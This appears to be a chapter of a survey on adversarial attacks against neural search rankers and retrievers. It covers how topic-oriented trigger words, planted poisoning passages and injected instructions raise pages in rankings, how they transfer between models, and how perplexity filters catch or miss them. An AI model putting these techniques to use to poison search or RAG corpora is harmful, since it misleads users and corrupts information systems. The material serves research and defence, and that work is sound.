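Most advertisers don't need a universal trigger. A shoe seller gains nothing from appearing in searches about tax returns but wants to reach people who type "shoes for running" or "hiking shoe". Liu and colleagues use this case to justify their study of topic-oriented triggers. Advertisers who pay for placement already choose keywords for a group of queries on one subject, and an attacker who edits pages has the same incentive. Altering one page so that it rises for twenty searches takes less work than altering a separate page for each search. A topic is also easier to target than all searches at once, because its queries share words that a trigger can repeat.

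### Grouping the queries

For their MS MARCO test, Liu and colleagues built 200 groups of 20 related queries, each starting from a query picked at random from the development set. The other 19 came from ORCAS, a log of more than 10 million distinct searches in which people clicked on MS MARCO documents. The researchers used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, to find the 100 ORCAS queries closest to each starting query, then picked 19 of them at random.

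The ClueWeb09 experiments used the 50 topics of the TREC 2012 Web Track, whose organisers had already divided each topic into subtopics that reflect different user needs. The resulting groups average 5.84 queries.

The queries within each MS MARCO group are probably more alike than those within each TREC group. The 100 nearest neighbours among 10 million searches are likely to be close rewordings of the starting query, whereas the TREC subtopics deliberately cover different needs.

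For each group, Liu and colleagues then chose ten documents to promote whose average rank across the group's queries was between 95 and 100 in lists of 100. Such a document is near the bottom for almost every query and can rise by about 96 places. They don't explain how they ranked a document that the first search had missed for one of the queries.

### Picking words one at a time

The attacker in this study sees only the order of the results, so Liu and colleagues first built a surrogate to imitate the target, a BERT ranker. They took the lists returned by the target and treated the top result of each MS MARCO list as relevant and the other 99 as non-relevant (for ClueWeb09, the top 20 and the other 80). They then trained a second BERT model, the surrogate, to score the relevant documents at least one point higher than the rest. On ordinary MS MARCO queries, the surrogate had a mean reciprocal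 rank of 0.354, compared with 0.386 for the target.

The trigger has five words and goes at the start of the document. Each position begins with BERT's mask token, and the attack fills the positions in order. At each step it computes HotFlip's dot products between gradients and word embeddings on the surrogate and adds them up over the group's queries. A small neural network, the policy, then converts the totals into a probability for each word:

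$$\pi = \text{softmax}\Big(\text{MLP}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|} E^{\top} g_i\Big)\Big)$$

$E$ is the embedding table, $g_i$ is the gradient for query $i$, $|Q|$ is the number of queries, and MLP is the small network. The attack adds the most probable word and moves on to the next position.

The policy improves through reinforcement learning. After each added word, the surrogate scores the altered document, and the attack turns the scores into a reward. Training then makes choices that earned high rewards more likely.

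The documents start near the bottom of the list, so a reward for reaching the top would be very rare. Liu and colleagues therefore use an anchor document slightly above the altered one as the goal for each query. The anchor starts one place above the altered document. It moves to five places above once the document has gained more than one place for every query, and to ten once it has gained more than five.

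Let $\Delta_q$ be the altered document's surrogate score for query $q$ minus the anchor's score. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -\xi & \text{if } \min_q \Delta_q < 0 \\ \max_q \Delta_q + N & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\xi$ is a fixed penalty and $N$ measures how natural the text is. (Without $N$, the average gain on MS MARCO rises slightly, from 36.7 to 39.2 places.) The table shows three candidate words for a group of three queries, with invented margins, a penalty of 1 and $N$ set to zero.

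| Word | $\Delta$, query 1 | $\Delta$, query 2 | $\Delta$, query 3 | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | +2.0 | +1.5 | −0.1 | 1.13 | −1.0 |
| *b* | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| *c* | +0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.37 | 0.9 |

A search for the highest average would choose *a*, which fails on query 3. By ruling out *a*, the method's reward favors success on the whole group.

However, the formula scores words that pass for every query by their largest margin on any single query, so it ranks *c* above *b* although *b* does twice as much for the weakest query. Replacing the maximum with the minimum would favour *b*, but Liu and colleagues do not report testing that version. The penalty is also the same however badly a word fails. Word *a* misses by only 0.1 but gets the same −1 as a word that fails badly on all three queries.

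### How far the documents rose

The table compares this method with three others that also put five words at the start of the document. QSR@100 is the percentage of documents that rose for every query in their group.

| Method | MS MARCO: average gain | MS MARCO: QSR@100 | MS MARCO: top ten | ClueWeb09: average gain | ClueWeb09: QSR@100 | ClueWeb09: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 36.7 | 48.6% | 6.5% | 32.1 | 70.0% | 4.7% |
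| Random words from the group's queries | 32.6 | 33.9% | 4.3% | 23.6 | 50.8% | 2.3% |
| PAT | 21.6 | 27.5% | 1.3% | 18.5 | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| HotFlip | 8.5 | 9.6% | 0.0% | 6.0 | 8.2% | 0.0% |

The trained policy came first on every measure, but a gain of 36.7 places takes a typical page from about rank 97 to about rank 61, where few users would find it. Only 6.5% of the documents reached the top ten, and 3.3% reached the top five. The attack therefore raises a page slightly for many searches but seldom makes it visible. This is partly due to the choice of pages, since a real shoe seller would start with a page about shoes, which would probably rank well above 95.

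The trigger's position affected how far documents rose, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiment on BERT. The average gain on MS MARCO was 36.7 places with the trigger at the start, 25.3 in the middle and 23.3 at the end.

Liu and colleagues also trained a policy that replaces 50 words of the document with synonyms instead of adding a trigger. It gained 27.8 places, fewer than the five-word trigger did. They suggest that the trigger does better because it can use any word in the vocabulary, while a synonym has to stay close to the word it replaces.

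Using an imperfect surrogate seems to have weakened the trained policy very little. When Liu and colleagues attacked the surrogate itself, so that the gradients came from the model under attack, the average gain was 37.2 places instead of 36.7. This is an easy case for a surrogate, because both models are BERT rankers and the surrogate learned from the target's own lists. The small difference still casts doubt on the earlier suggestion that HotFlip did worse here than in Wang and colleagues' experiment because it used a surrogate's gradients. The starting ranks may matter more, since Wang and colleagues included documents nearer the middle of the list, which seem easier to move.

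### Why stuffing comes so close

Placing random words from the group's queries at the start of a page requires no surrogate, gradients or training, yet it achieved 89% of the trained policy's average gain on MS MARCO. An example from Liu and colleagues shows why. The group's starting query asks whether a particular resort is all-inclusive, its keywords are "all inclusive resorts", and the target is a resort hotel's page with an average rank of 98.5. The trained policy chose those keywords, with "resort" in the singular, and added the word "was". PAT's trigger also contains "all" and pieces built around "inclusive" and "resort". The policy's trigger raised the page to an average rank of 18.3, and PAT's raised it to 31.6.

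In this case the trained policy had learned to stuff keywords effectively. The page may also have deserved some of its rise, since it is about a resort.

Stuffing falls further short of the policy when the queries have less in common. On ClueWeb09, whose subtopics differ more, it achieved 74% of the policy's average gain.

The trained policy's main advantage over random words is that it more often promotes a document for every query in the group. On MS MARCO, it gained only 4 more places than random words did, but it raised 48.6% of documents for all the queries in the group, compared with 33.9% for random words. Random words often promoted a document for only some of the queries. The policy's triggers were also harder for a spam detector to catch.

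Stuffing that favors words shared by many queries in the group might close more of the gap. Suppose each of 20 queries consists of "shoe" and one word of its own. An attacker who randomly picks five of the 21 distinct words includes "shoe" only 24% of the time, compared with 97% for one who draws five times with replacement from all 40 words, counting repeats. Liu and colleagues don't say which method they used, and they didn't test adding the five most common words in the group. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the policy's advantage comes from training rather than from choosing common words.

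### Smaller groups

Liu and colleagues suggest that QSR@100 is generally higher on ClueWeb09 because its groups are smaller. This is probably right, since each extra query is another chance to fail. Larger groups also make the search harder. If a candidate word has an independent 80% chance of clearing the anchor for each of twenty queries, it clears all twenty only about 1% of the time, so the policy would at first receive almost only penalties.

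Word coverage supports the same conclusion. The average ClueWeb09 query group contains about 46 words, counting repeats, and the average MS MARCO group contains about 94, so five added words can cover a larger share of a ClueWeb09 group.

The HotFlip results don't fit this account. Its QSR@100 was slightly lower on ClueWeb09 (8.2%) than on MS MARCO (9.6%), although ClueWeb09's query groups were less than a third of the size. Success on different queries is also far from independent. If it were independent, lifting 9.6% of documents for all 20 queries would require a success rate of about 89% per query, and practically every document would then rise for at least half of its group. HotFlip achieved this for only 50.3% of documents. Some pages must therefore rise for nearly every query while others rise for few, and the more success clusters in this way, the less a larger group reduces the attacker's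 success.

The two collections also differ in their rankers and in average page length, which is 408 words on MS MARCO and 796 on ClueWeb09. Repeating the attack on MS MARCO with groups of six queries instead of 20 would isolate the effect of group size. It would also show whether documents in small groups rise further or only more consistently. On ClueWeb09, documents rose for more of their queries but by fewer places, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise in the unprocessed web pages.

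### New queries on the same topic

The shoe seller can't list every search in advance, so a trigger for the topic has to work for queries that the attacker never tried. Liu and colleagues trained and tested on the same query groups, so they did not test this. Their setup suits an attacker with a fixed list of target searches, but it doesn't show how far the gain extends to other queries on the topic.

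Each MS MARCO group uses 19 of the 100 nearest ORCAS queries, so the other 81 could be used to test the group's trigger. A trigger made of words that most of the group shares should do well on them, while one with words that suit only a few of the 20 queries would probably lose some of its effect.

This attack also lacks independent confirmation. *Topic-FlipRAG* leaves it out of its comparisons, citing an "incomplete implementation". In their next attack, *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2024) went back to one query per document and combined changes to words, phrases and sentences. They kept a similar reward, with a fixed penalty for any change that lowers the surrogate's score. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) found no public code for this later attack and too little detail in the paper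 to reproduce it faithfully.

Bigdeli and colleagues also target a single query per document. They insert sentences into documents, record how each one changes the document's rank, and fine-tune an LLM on the results to write an effective sentence in one attempt. They report that earlier attacks on clusters of queries mostly targeted bi-encoders, and that at least one of these attacks also works on unseen queries and in other subject areas. Li and colleagues' planted passages belong to this line of work and also reached the top 20 for some new questions. These results are only loosely comparable, because such attacks add made-up passages to the collection instead of promoting an existing page.

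*Topic-FlipRAG* is the closest successor to the topic-oriented attack. It sorts MS MARCO queries into clusters and keeps only large clusters with varied queries, which leaves 29 topics of about 22 queries each. An LLM first edits the target passage to mention the topic's main points, changing at most 20% of the text. A gradient search on a public BERT ranker then adds a ten-token trigger that raises the passage's average score over the topic's queries.

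For each topic, the attack promoted the passage with the worst average rank among 1,000. The results below come from the same BERT ranker that supplied the gradients.

| Method | Share of query-passage pairs that rose | Average gain, of 1,000 ranks | Reached the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits plus trigger | 99.3% | 521 | 18.4% |
| Song and colleagues' relaxed search | 93.2% | 245 | 0.5% |
| PAT | 89.6% | 208 | 0.3% |
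| One random query from the topic | 64.4% | 74 | 2.9% |

Stuffing fell far behind here, probably because the queries are deliberately varied and the baseline inserts only one of them. It still put more passages into the top 50 than either of the older gradient methods, which raised the passage for far more queries but rarely far enough to get there. The copied query is one of about 22 in the topic, or 4.5%, so it could account for most of stuffing's 2.9%.

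In separate tests of each stage on opinion topics, the share of the top three results that argued for the attacker's side rose from 43% to 51% with the edits alone, 59% with the trigger alone and 70% with both. The combined gain was roughly the sum of the two separate gains. However, the paper's main results cover only queries that the attack had used, and the MS MARCO figures come from a small sample of 29 target passages.

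*DiscourseFlip* (2026) defines a topic more broadly, as a network of related entities, events and subtopics, each with its own test query. It plants documents that shift the opinions expressed in generated text on average across the network. A document about a related subject can then influence the opinion expressed on the main one, which would make the attack harder to trace.

Work on legitimate editing comes closer to testing on new queries. In *IF-GEO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an LLM reads a page, guesses which queries it should serve and requests edits for each. The requests often conflict, because a page has limited room and a change that helps one query can hurt another. The LLM weighs each request by the query's estimated popularity and how badly the edit is needed for that query, then merges the requests into one plan. The evaluation uses five related queries per page from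 an existing benchmark. If the LLM never saw those five, as the description suggests, this is a fair test of new queries on the topic. The edited pages gained 11.0 points on a measure of visibility in the generated answer, compared with 7.6 for the best rival method.

Zhou and colleagues also measure damage, which an average gain conceals. Their worst-case figure is the lowest gain for any query. Downside risk is the average of the squared losses, with gains counted as zero:

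$$\text{DR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(\min(0, \Delta v_i)\big)^2$$

where $\Delta v_i$ is the gain for query $i$ and $m$ is the number of queries. For the page used earlier to illustrate mean rank change, which moved by +50, +5, −4 and +50 places, the worst case is −4 and the downside risk is 4. If it fell by 40 places instead of 4, the success rate would still be 75% but the downside risk would be 400. A trigger evaluation that reported these figures alongside QSR would reveal pages that pay for their gains with a collapse on one search.

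### Publishers competing over several queries

Other shoe sellers can rewrite their pages too. Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024), in *Competitive Retrieval*, analyse this competition as a game. Each of $n$ publishers writes one document and divides its emphasis among $m$ queries, with shares that add up to at most 1. A document's score for a query rises with its emphasis on that query up to a peak $p$, then falls, as it might when a search engine penalises excessive repetition. Publishers are rewarded for the number of queries for which their document ranks first, and tied documents share the win.

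The game is stable, or in equilibrium, if no publisher can gain by rewriting while the others stand still. With a single query, a stable outcome always exists. With several, Nachimovsky and Raiber prove that one exists only if

$$p \le \frac{1}{\max\left(\lceil 2m/n - 1\rceil,\ 1\right)}$$

With two sellers and three queries, the peak must be at most 1/2. With 20 queries, it must be at most 1/19 for two sellers and at most 1/3 for ten. When there are at least as many sellers as queries, the game always has a stable outcome, because the sellers can divide the queries among themselves. The game becomes unstable when a few sellers compete over many queries and no page has room to serve them all fully, because a rival can always find a query to take.

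Even when a stable outcome exists, the sellers may never reach it. This example from the paper has two sellers, three queries and a peak of 1/2, and the sellers take turns writing the best reply to each other. The brackets show the emphasis on each query.

| Step | Seller A | Seller B | Queries won by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 2 and 1 |
| B rewrites | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0 and 3 |
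| A rewrites | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 2 and 1 |
| B rewrites | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0, 0.4, 0.3) | 1 and 2 |

The last row is the first row with the sellers swapped and the order of the queries reversed, so the cycle can repeat forever. If both sellers wrote (0.5, 0.5, 0), neither could gain by changing, but the sequence doesn't lead them there.

Nachimovsky and Raiber also ran contests with 84 students, who revised short documents over ten rounds to rank high for three queries on the same topic. Each game had five documents, some written by GPT-3.5. One version used a BERT cross-encoder as the ranker. Another used LambdaMART, an older kind of model, with nine features including BM25, a BERT score and document length.

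With LambdaMART, at least 65% of the documents that won any query won all three. With BERT, fewer than 9% did, whether or not the students could use AI writing tools, and more than 60% won only one query. BERT's rankings for the three queries were also less similar than LambdaMART's. One likely reason is that four of LambdaMART's nine features don't depend on the query, so a document that does well on them has an advantage for every query on the topic.

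The topic-oriented attack lifted nearly half of its MS MARCO documents for all 20 queries against a BERT ranker, which seems to conflict with BERT's sensitivity to wording. But the attack counted any rise from the bottom of a list, while the students had to reach first place against documents that assessors almost always judged relevant. Few of the attacked documents reached the top ten, which suggests that high ranks were hard to reach with the attack too.

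The students' documents also became longer and more varied over the rounds, whereas the writing in an earlier contest over single queries had become less varied. Competing for a topic apparently encourages writers to cover it more broadly, which may help readers.

*On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (2024) uses the multiple-query game, with the "queries" representing types of content or aspects of a single query. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) studies the related case of search engines that diversify their results, and considers only edits that don't lower a document's quality.

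In the multiple-query game, emphasizing one query on a page leaves less room for the others. A trigger would weaken this trade-off, because five words that raise the page's score for the whole topic take up almost no space. As with a universal trigger, the advantage would shrink once rivals copied it, and the students did tend to copy content from earlier winners.

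## Do triggers transfer between models?

The shoe seller has no copy of the search engine's ranker, so the seller has to find a phrase on a public model and hope that it also works on the engine's ranker. Training a surrogate on the engine's results makes the two models more alike, but it takes many searches. The seller could skip those searches if a phrase transferred without this training.

### Four kinds of transfer

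A trigger can transfer to new queries, new documents, other sizes of the same model, or models with different architectures. A trigger that works on new queries and documents is universal for one ranker. If it also works on other sizes and architectures, an attacker could use it against search engines whose rankers they have never seen. A trigger can transfer across queries and documents without transferring across models, and vice versa, so each kind of transfer needs its own test.

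*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) and *Phantom* (2024) also provide evidence, from bi-encoders. In both, the attacker plants whole made-up passages in the collection instead of adding words to existing pages, so the question of whether a trigger works on new documents doesn't arise.

| Study | New queries | New documents | Another size | Another architecture |
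|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No separate test set | No separate test set | No | No |
| Parry and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Four sizes of monoT5 | Three other neural models and BM25 |
| Liu and colleagues, topic-oriented triggers | No | No, one trigger per document | No | No, BERT surrogate and BERT target |
| Qian and colleagues, Yin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many LLMs |
| Bigdeli and colleagues | No, one query per document | No | No | Four models |
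| Zhong and colleagues | Yes, including new subject areas | Does not apply | No | Attacks on six retrievers |
| *Phantom* | Yes, on another dataset | Does not apply | No | Two other retrievers |

Wang and colleagues had a universal trigger for each of their two BERT rankers, but they don't report trying either trigger on the other ranker.

### The same phrases on five rankers

Parry and colleagues made the broadest comparison for short phrases. They injected the words and phrases from their monoT5 test into passages ranked by four other models: BM25, the cross-encoder ELECTRA, and the bi-encoders TAS-B (one vector per passage) and ColBERT (one vector per token). The table gives the mean rank change among 1,000 candidates on the 2019 TREC queries, with the base version of monoT5.

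| Phrase | monoT5 | ELECTRA | TAS-B | ColBERT | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "relevant:" | +63.6 | +6.9 | +4.7 | +5.3 | −22.0 |
| "relevant: false" | +47.4 | +3.2 | +9.6 | +6.8 | −41.1 |
| "information:" (control) | +57.4 | −2.1 | −1.1 | −10.3 | −2.4 |
| "information: bar" (control) | +31.6 | −15.4 | −3.5 | −12.3 | −22.0 |
| "pertinent" | −4.7 | +30.1 | +15.4 | −1.0 | −22.0 |
| "significant" | +11.3 | +27.1 | +10.8 | +2.0 | −22.0 |
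| "important" | −5.2 | +25.6 | +4.7 | +1.7 | −22.0 |
| "relevancy" | +12.9 | +27.6 | −1.4 | +7.1 | −22.0 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that their attacks transfer to other kinds of model. The table supports this only loosely, because some injected words raise passages on ELECTRA, but they are mostly not the ones that work on monoT5. An attacker who chose the best phrase on monoT5, "relevant:", would gain 6.9 places on ELECTRA instead of 63.6. One who chose "pertinent" based on ELECTRA would lose 4.7 places on monoT5.

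The control phrases had little effect on the other models and often lowered passages' ranks. The main exception is the nonsense word "baz", which raised passages by an average of 10.7 places on ELECTRA for the 2020 queries, although only 49% of the passages moved up.

As in the monoT5 test, each figure comes from the best setting for that model. The best setting for "relevant:" was five copies, at the start of the passage on monoT5 and at the end on ELECTRA. The table therefore shows whether a word can help on each model, but not what happens when an attacker copies a trigger with its setting from one model to another, which would probably do worse.

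"Significant" comes closest to working on every model. It was the only one of the 21 phrases to raise passages on all seven neural models on the 2019 queries, counting the four sizes of monoT5 separately. The gain ranged from 0.4 places on the large monoT5 to 27.1 on ELECTRA. The best results across the models came from four different combinations of position and repetition. On the 2020 queries, the phrase lowered passages slightly on ColBERT.

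The models differed much less when Parry and colleagues measured the harm to search quality. With the most damaging injection in every non-relevant passage, nDCG@10 on the 2019 queries fell by 0.03 for monoT5 and by 0.02 for ELECTRA, TAS-B and ColBERT (the drop for ColBERT was not statistically significant). BM25 stayed at 0.48. Because the injection was chosen separately for each passage and model, a model's results could get worse even if most phrases had little effect on it.

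### Why the models react differently

Liu and colleagues, in their survey of robust search models, write every ranker in the same general form:

$$f(q,d) = g\big(\psi(q),\ \phi(d),\ \eta(q,d)\big)$$

Here $\psi$ extracts features from the query, $\phi$ extracts features from the document, $\eta$ extracts features from the two together, and $g$ combines them into a score. Bi-encoders often lack $\eta$, in which case a universal trigger can act only on the document's features. In a cross-encoder, the trigger can also interfere with how the model compares the document to the query.

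BM25 only penalises the added words, because they make the document longer without matching the query. With common settings, adding one word to a 50-word passage of average length lowers the score from each query word that appears once by about 0.8%. That was enough to move a passage down 22 places, because many of the 1,000 candidates have almost the same score. Two extra words moved it down 41. "Information:" moved it down only 2.4 places because the search software ignores "information" as a common word. The altered passage tied with the original, and the small drop came from how the software broke the tie.

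**ColBERT** compares each query token with every document token and keeps only the best match. The score is

$$S(q,d) = \sum_i \max_j\ q_i \cdot d_j$$

where $q_i$ and $d_j$ are the token vectors. Suppose a query has three tokens whose best matches in a passage score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for a total of 2.4. An added word that scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 against them changes nothing. Parry and colleagues give this as the reason that ColBERT mostly ignored the synonyms.

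The formula also implies that adding words can't lower a passage's score unless the other vectors change. Yet adding "information: bar" lowered passages by 12.3 places, so it must have changed the vectors of the words around it. This is possible because ColBERT's encoder processes the whole passage before producing any vectors.

TAS-B represents a passage as a single vector, which an added phrase shifts by $\Delta$. The score for query $q$ changes by $q \cdot \Delta$, so a phrase is universal only if its shift points in roughly the same direction as most query vectors. Adding "pertinent" moved passages up 15.4 places on average but raised only 56% of them, so it helped some a great deal and left the rest unchanged or worse off.

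The two cross-encoders differ mainly in which text raises a document's score. ELECTRA's input has no labels like those in monoT5's prompt, so "information: bar" is probably just unrelated text to it. "Relevant: bar" also affects the two models differently, promoting documents by 32.0 places on monoT5 but demoting them by 7.7 on ELECTRA.

ELECTRA instead ranked passages higher when they included words of praise. "Pertinent", "significant" and "important" each improved the rank of at least 75% of passages. "Related" and "associated", which indicate a connection to the topic but not importance, had almost no effect. With so few words, the pattern could be a coincidence.

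### Start or end?

monoT5 almost always did best when the injected words came at the start of a passage. The BERT-type models generally did best when the words came at the end. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that BERT rankers react most strongly to changes at the start of a document.

Wang and colleagues ran a gradient search for each position and measured how far the document moved, up or down, while Parry and colleagues used fixed words and looked for the largest rise. A position can have the most influence without being the best place for a weak trigger, because unrelated text also lowers the document's rank the most there.

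For example, suppose an ordinary word has a benefit of 2 at the start of a document and 1 at the end, while the harm of adding unrelated text is 4 at the start and 0.5 at the end. The word would lower the score by 2 at the start but raise it by 0.5 at the end. An optimised trigger with benefits of 20 and 10 would raise the score by 16 at the start and 9.5 at the end.

This can't be the whole explanation, since some of ELECTRA's gains from triggers at the end of the text were large. The studies also used different rankers and texts. Wang and colleagues tested positions on long web pages, while Parry and colleagues used short passages.

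Parry and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know which model a search engine uses may be safer adding words at the end of a document. Against monoT5, however, the attacker would miss out on the largest gains in the study and might lower the document's rank. The advice suits newer LLM rerankers better, as they often respond more to instructions at the end.

### One passage for many queries

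Bi-encoders allow a more direct universal attack that uses planted passages. Zhong and colleagues designed it, then built 50-token passages and tested them against ColBERT and five retrievers that use a single vector per passage. Li and colleagues later reproduced the attack.

Their design properly tests transfer to new queries. They built the passages using training queries from Natural Questions or MS MARCO, then counted how many separate test queries returned at least one planted passage near the top. They also tested the passages on seven other collections, including Quora questions, scientific documents and financial documents.

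The attack places one text's vector close to many query vectors. Suppose every query vector has length 1, with a component of 0.6 in a direction shared by all queries and 0.8 in a direction of its own. A genuine answer whose vector equals the query's scores 1. A planted passage whose vector points in the shared direction and has length $L$ scores $0.6L$ for every query. At length 1 it ranks below the genuine answer, but at length 2 it scores 1.2 and ranks above every such answer.

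The attack is therefore easier if a retriever's query vectors have much in common or if its passage vectors can be very long. With a shared component of only 0.2, the passage's vector would need a length of more than 5. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues' single passage worked so much better against Contriever than against ANCE.

*Phantom* plants a passage that should appear only when the user's query contains a particular word, and tests it on other datasets and other models. A passage built with MS MARCO reached the top five results for Natural Questions queries 100% of the time. A passage built for Contriever reached the top five only 16% of the time on Contriever-MS, the same model after further training on MS MARCO, and never on DPR or ANCE. The attack also depends on the chosen word, as only about half of the 198 words tested led to more than one success.

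The contrast makes sense because the same encoder maps new queries to roughly the same region of its vector space, while a different encoder assigns its own vectors to the same tokens. Nonsense text has no meaning that both encoders could capture, so its position in the second encoder's space is close to arbitrary.

*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes its attack as transferable. The attack rewrites an existing document into nonsense with very different tokens while keeping its vector nearly the same, and it uses no queries. Because each text is made to match a particular document or cluster of documents, successful transfer would be weak evidence that a single passage meant for every query also transfers.

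### Does reranking remove the passages?

In a two-stage system, a universal passage retrieved by a bi-encoder must also score well with the reranker to rank highly. A cross-encoder doesn't use the bi-encoder's vectors, so optimising the passage against the bi-encoder gives it no direct advantage in reranking. The passage is also unrelated nonsense for most queries, so a reranker would probably move it down, though neural rerankers sometimes give odd text high scores. The passage would still take up a place among the candidates, but losing a few places out of 100 rarely matters.

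*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) designs planted passages to survive reranking. Each passage opens with text related to the query, continues with a self-contained explanation, and includes coherent supporting content around the attacker's message. The method also averages its objective over several wordings of the query so that the passage works for paraphrases. These passages are therefore much closer to topic-oriented text than to a universal trigger.

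Triggers also have to survive chunking, which cuts documents into pieces before indexing them. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* uses chunks of 128, 256 and 512 characters. A 50-token passage has roughly 200 to 250 characters, so the smallest setting would split it in two, and neither half would have the vector that the whole passage was optimized to have.

An attacker could try to get through both retrieval and reranking by combining a universal passage with a trigger for the reranker. But the trigger would change the passage's vector, and the passage's nonsense text would lower its reranker score, so a single search would have to optimize the text for both models. *Illusions of Relevance* tests a simpler approach, injecting query text or other content into passages, on retrievers, rerankers and LLM judges.

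### Shared training against fitted gradients

Triggers may transfer between models, mainly because many rankers start from similar pre-trained models and may inherit the same preferences. Most rankers are also trained on MS MARCO, so they may pick up the same biases from its labels. The main reason to doubt transfer is that a gradient search fits the trigger to one model's weights, so the trigger may exploit quirks that no other model shares.

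Parry and colleagues tested phrases that did not come from a gradient search, so their results help judge the first two arguments. The table gives rank correlations that show how closely pairs of models agree when ordering 19 phrases from most to least helpful on the 2019 queries. The correlation is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Models compared | Rank correlation |
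|---|---|
| monoT5 small and base | 0.84 |
| monoT5 base and large | 0.33 |
| monoT5 base and 3B | −0.02 |
| ELECTRA and ColBERT | 0.70 |
| ELECTRA and TAS-B | 0.67 |
| monoT5 base and ELECTRA | −0.19 |

With 19 phrases, a correlation between about −0.46 and 0.46 could easily be chance. The two smallest versions of monoT5 agree closely, but the agreement disappears by the largest version. ELECTRA agrees with both bi-encoders, although they compute scores differently. ELECTRA doesn't agree with monoT5, although both are cross-encoders trained on MS MARCO, so training two rankers on the same data isn't enough to make them favour the same words.

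The agreement among the BERT-type models fits the pre-training argument. However, these models also lack monoT5's labelled prompt, which could explain the difference just as well.

The evidence from optimised text supports the sceptics more strongly. The 16% result for Contriever-MS shows that an optimised passage can lose most of its effect after the same model is trained further. Li and colleagues tried passages built with HotFlip on other retrievers and concluded that the method doesn't generalise well across models. In the study that introduced the PAT search, Liu and colleagues built triggers on surrogates of two rankers. The triggers worked on the ranker that their surrogate imitated but were weaker on the other one. The researchers attribute this to the surrogates having learned different things from their targets.

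A surrogate therefore helps because it resembles its target in detail, and general similarities such as shared training data don't guarantee that resemblance. Triggers that depend on an ability many models share transfer better. For example, injected instructions worked on many LLMs, though rarely on the encoder-decoder Flan-T5.

### Newer models

Bigdeli and colleagues ran one of the few transfer tests on recent models. They took sentences that an LLM had written to promote a document for one query and tried them on two BERT-type models (DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA), the recent bi-encoder Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and RankLLM, which ranks with an LLM.

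Their text transferred well. On ELECTRA, 43.1% of the easier target documents reached the top ten and 92.1% reached the top 50. On the embedding model, all of the harder target documents rose, and more than 31% reached the top 50. The best rival method moved 27.4% into the top 50, so a large part of the success doesn't depend on their particular method.

Bigdeli and colleagues attribute transfer to signals of matching meaning that different models share. A sentence that appears to answer the query should raise a document's score on any competent ranker, but it would be useless for an unrelated query. Universal triggers can't rely on this signal, which is probably why they transfer less well.

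None of the four models is a commercial reranking service, which is harder to attack because the attacker can't see its weights and may not know what kind of model it uses. The closest evidence is the success of injected instructions against GPT-4.1-mini. But that model is a general-purpose LLM with a ranking prompt, so we can infer little from it about whether "significant" or "information:" would change a page's rank in a service built only to score relevance.

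## Fluent triggers and perplexity filters

The universal trigger from Wang and colleagues' BERT experiment consists of the words "hinduism", "earthquakes", "childbirth", "tornadoes" and "Wikipedia", and a page that opens with them looks wrong to any reader. A search engine can look for such text automatically with a language model, which estimates how likely each word is given the words before it. Attackers can respond by searching for triggers that read like ordinary prose, but these usually raise a page's rank less.

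### Measuring how surprising a text is

The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

$-\ln P$ is the surprise of one token, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 1 in 20 has a surprise of 3.0 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 22,000 has a surprise of 10. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over the text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely tokens.

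Suppose ordinary text carries 3.0 nats per token and an attacker adds five trigger tokens that carry 10 nats each.

| Text that the filter scores | Total surprise | Tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-token page, no trigger | 600 | 200 | 20 |
| 200-token page with the trigger | 650 | 205 | 24 |
| 50-token passage with the trigger | 200 | 55 | 38 |
| Ten-token window that contains the trigger | 65 | 10 | 665 |

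The trigger is harder to detect by perplexity on a longer page. On a page of 1,000 tokens, the same five tokens would raise the perplexity only to 20.8. Even the short passage's perplexity of 38 is unremarkable. Bigdeli and colleagues measured real MS MARCO passages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found an average perplexity of 37.3 for passages from the middle of the rankings and 51.4 for passages near the bottom of a list of 1,000.

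A filter that slides a short window along the text avoids this dilution, because the window with the trigger has much higher perplexity than the text around it. But it also has many more chances to raise a false alarm, since a 200-token page contains 191 ten-token windows. If one ordinary window in 1,000 exceeded the threshold and the windows were independent, the filter would flag 17% of clean pages. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above the rate for a single window.

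### Ordinary text that looks like a trigger

Lists of names are likely to cause false alarms. If a writer is equally likely to choose any of 20,000 surnames, each one carries 9.9 nats, about as much as a trigger token. Five surnames separated by predictable commas would give a ten-token window a perplexity of about 150, compared with 20 for ordinary prose. Part numbers, chemical names and ingredient lists have the same problem, and a model trained mostly on prose would also assign high perplexity to computer code. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging a staff directory would miss milder triggers.

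Web pages often already contain clutter. In one example from the topic-oriented attack on groups of related queries, the promoted hotel page begins with menu text such as "Skip to main content" and an invitation to sign in for a discount. A few stray words at the top of that page would be harder to spot than in a clean paragraph.

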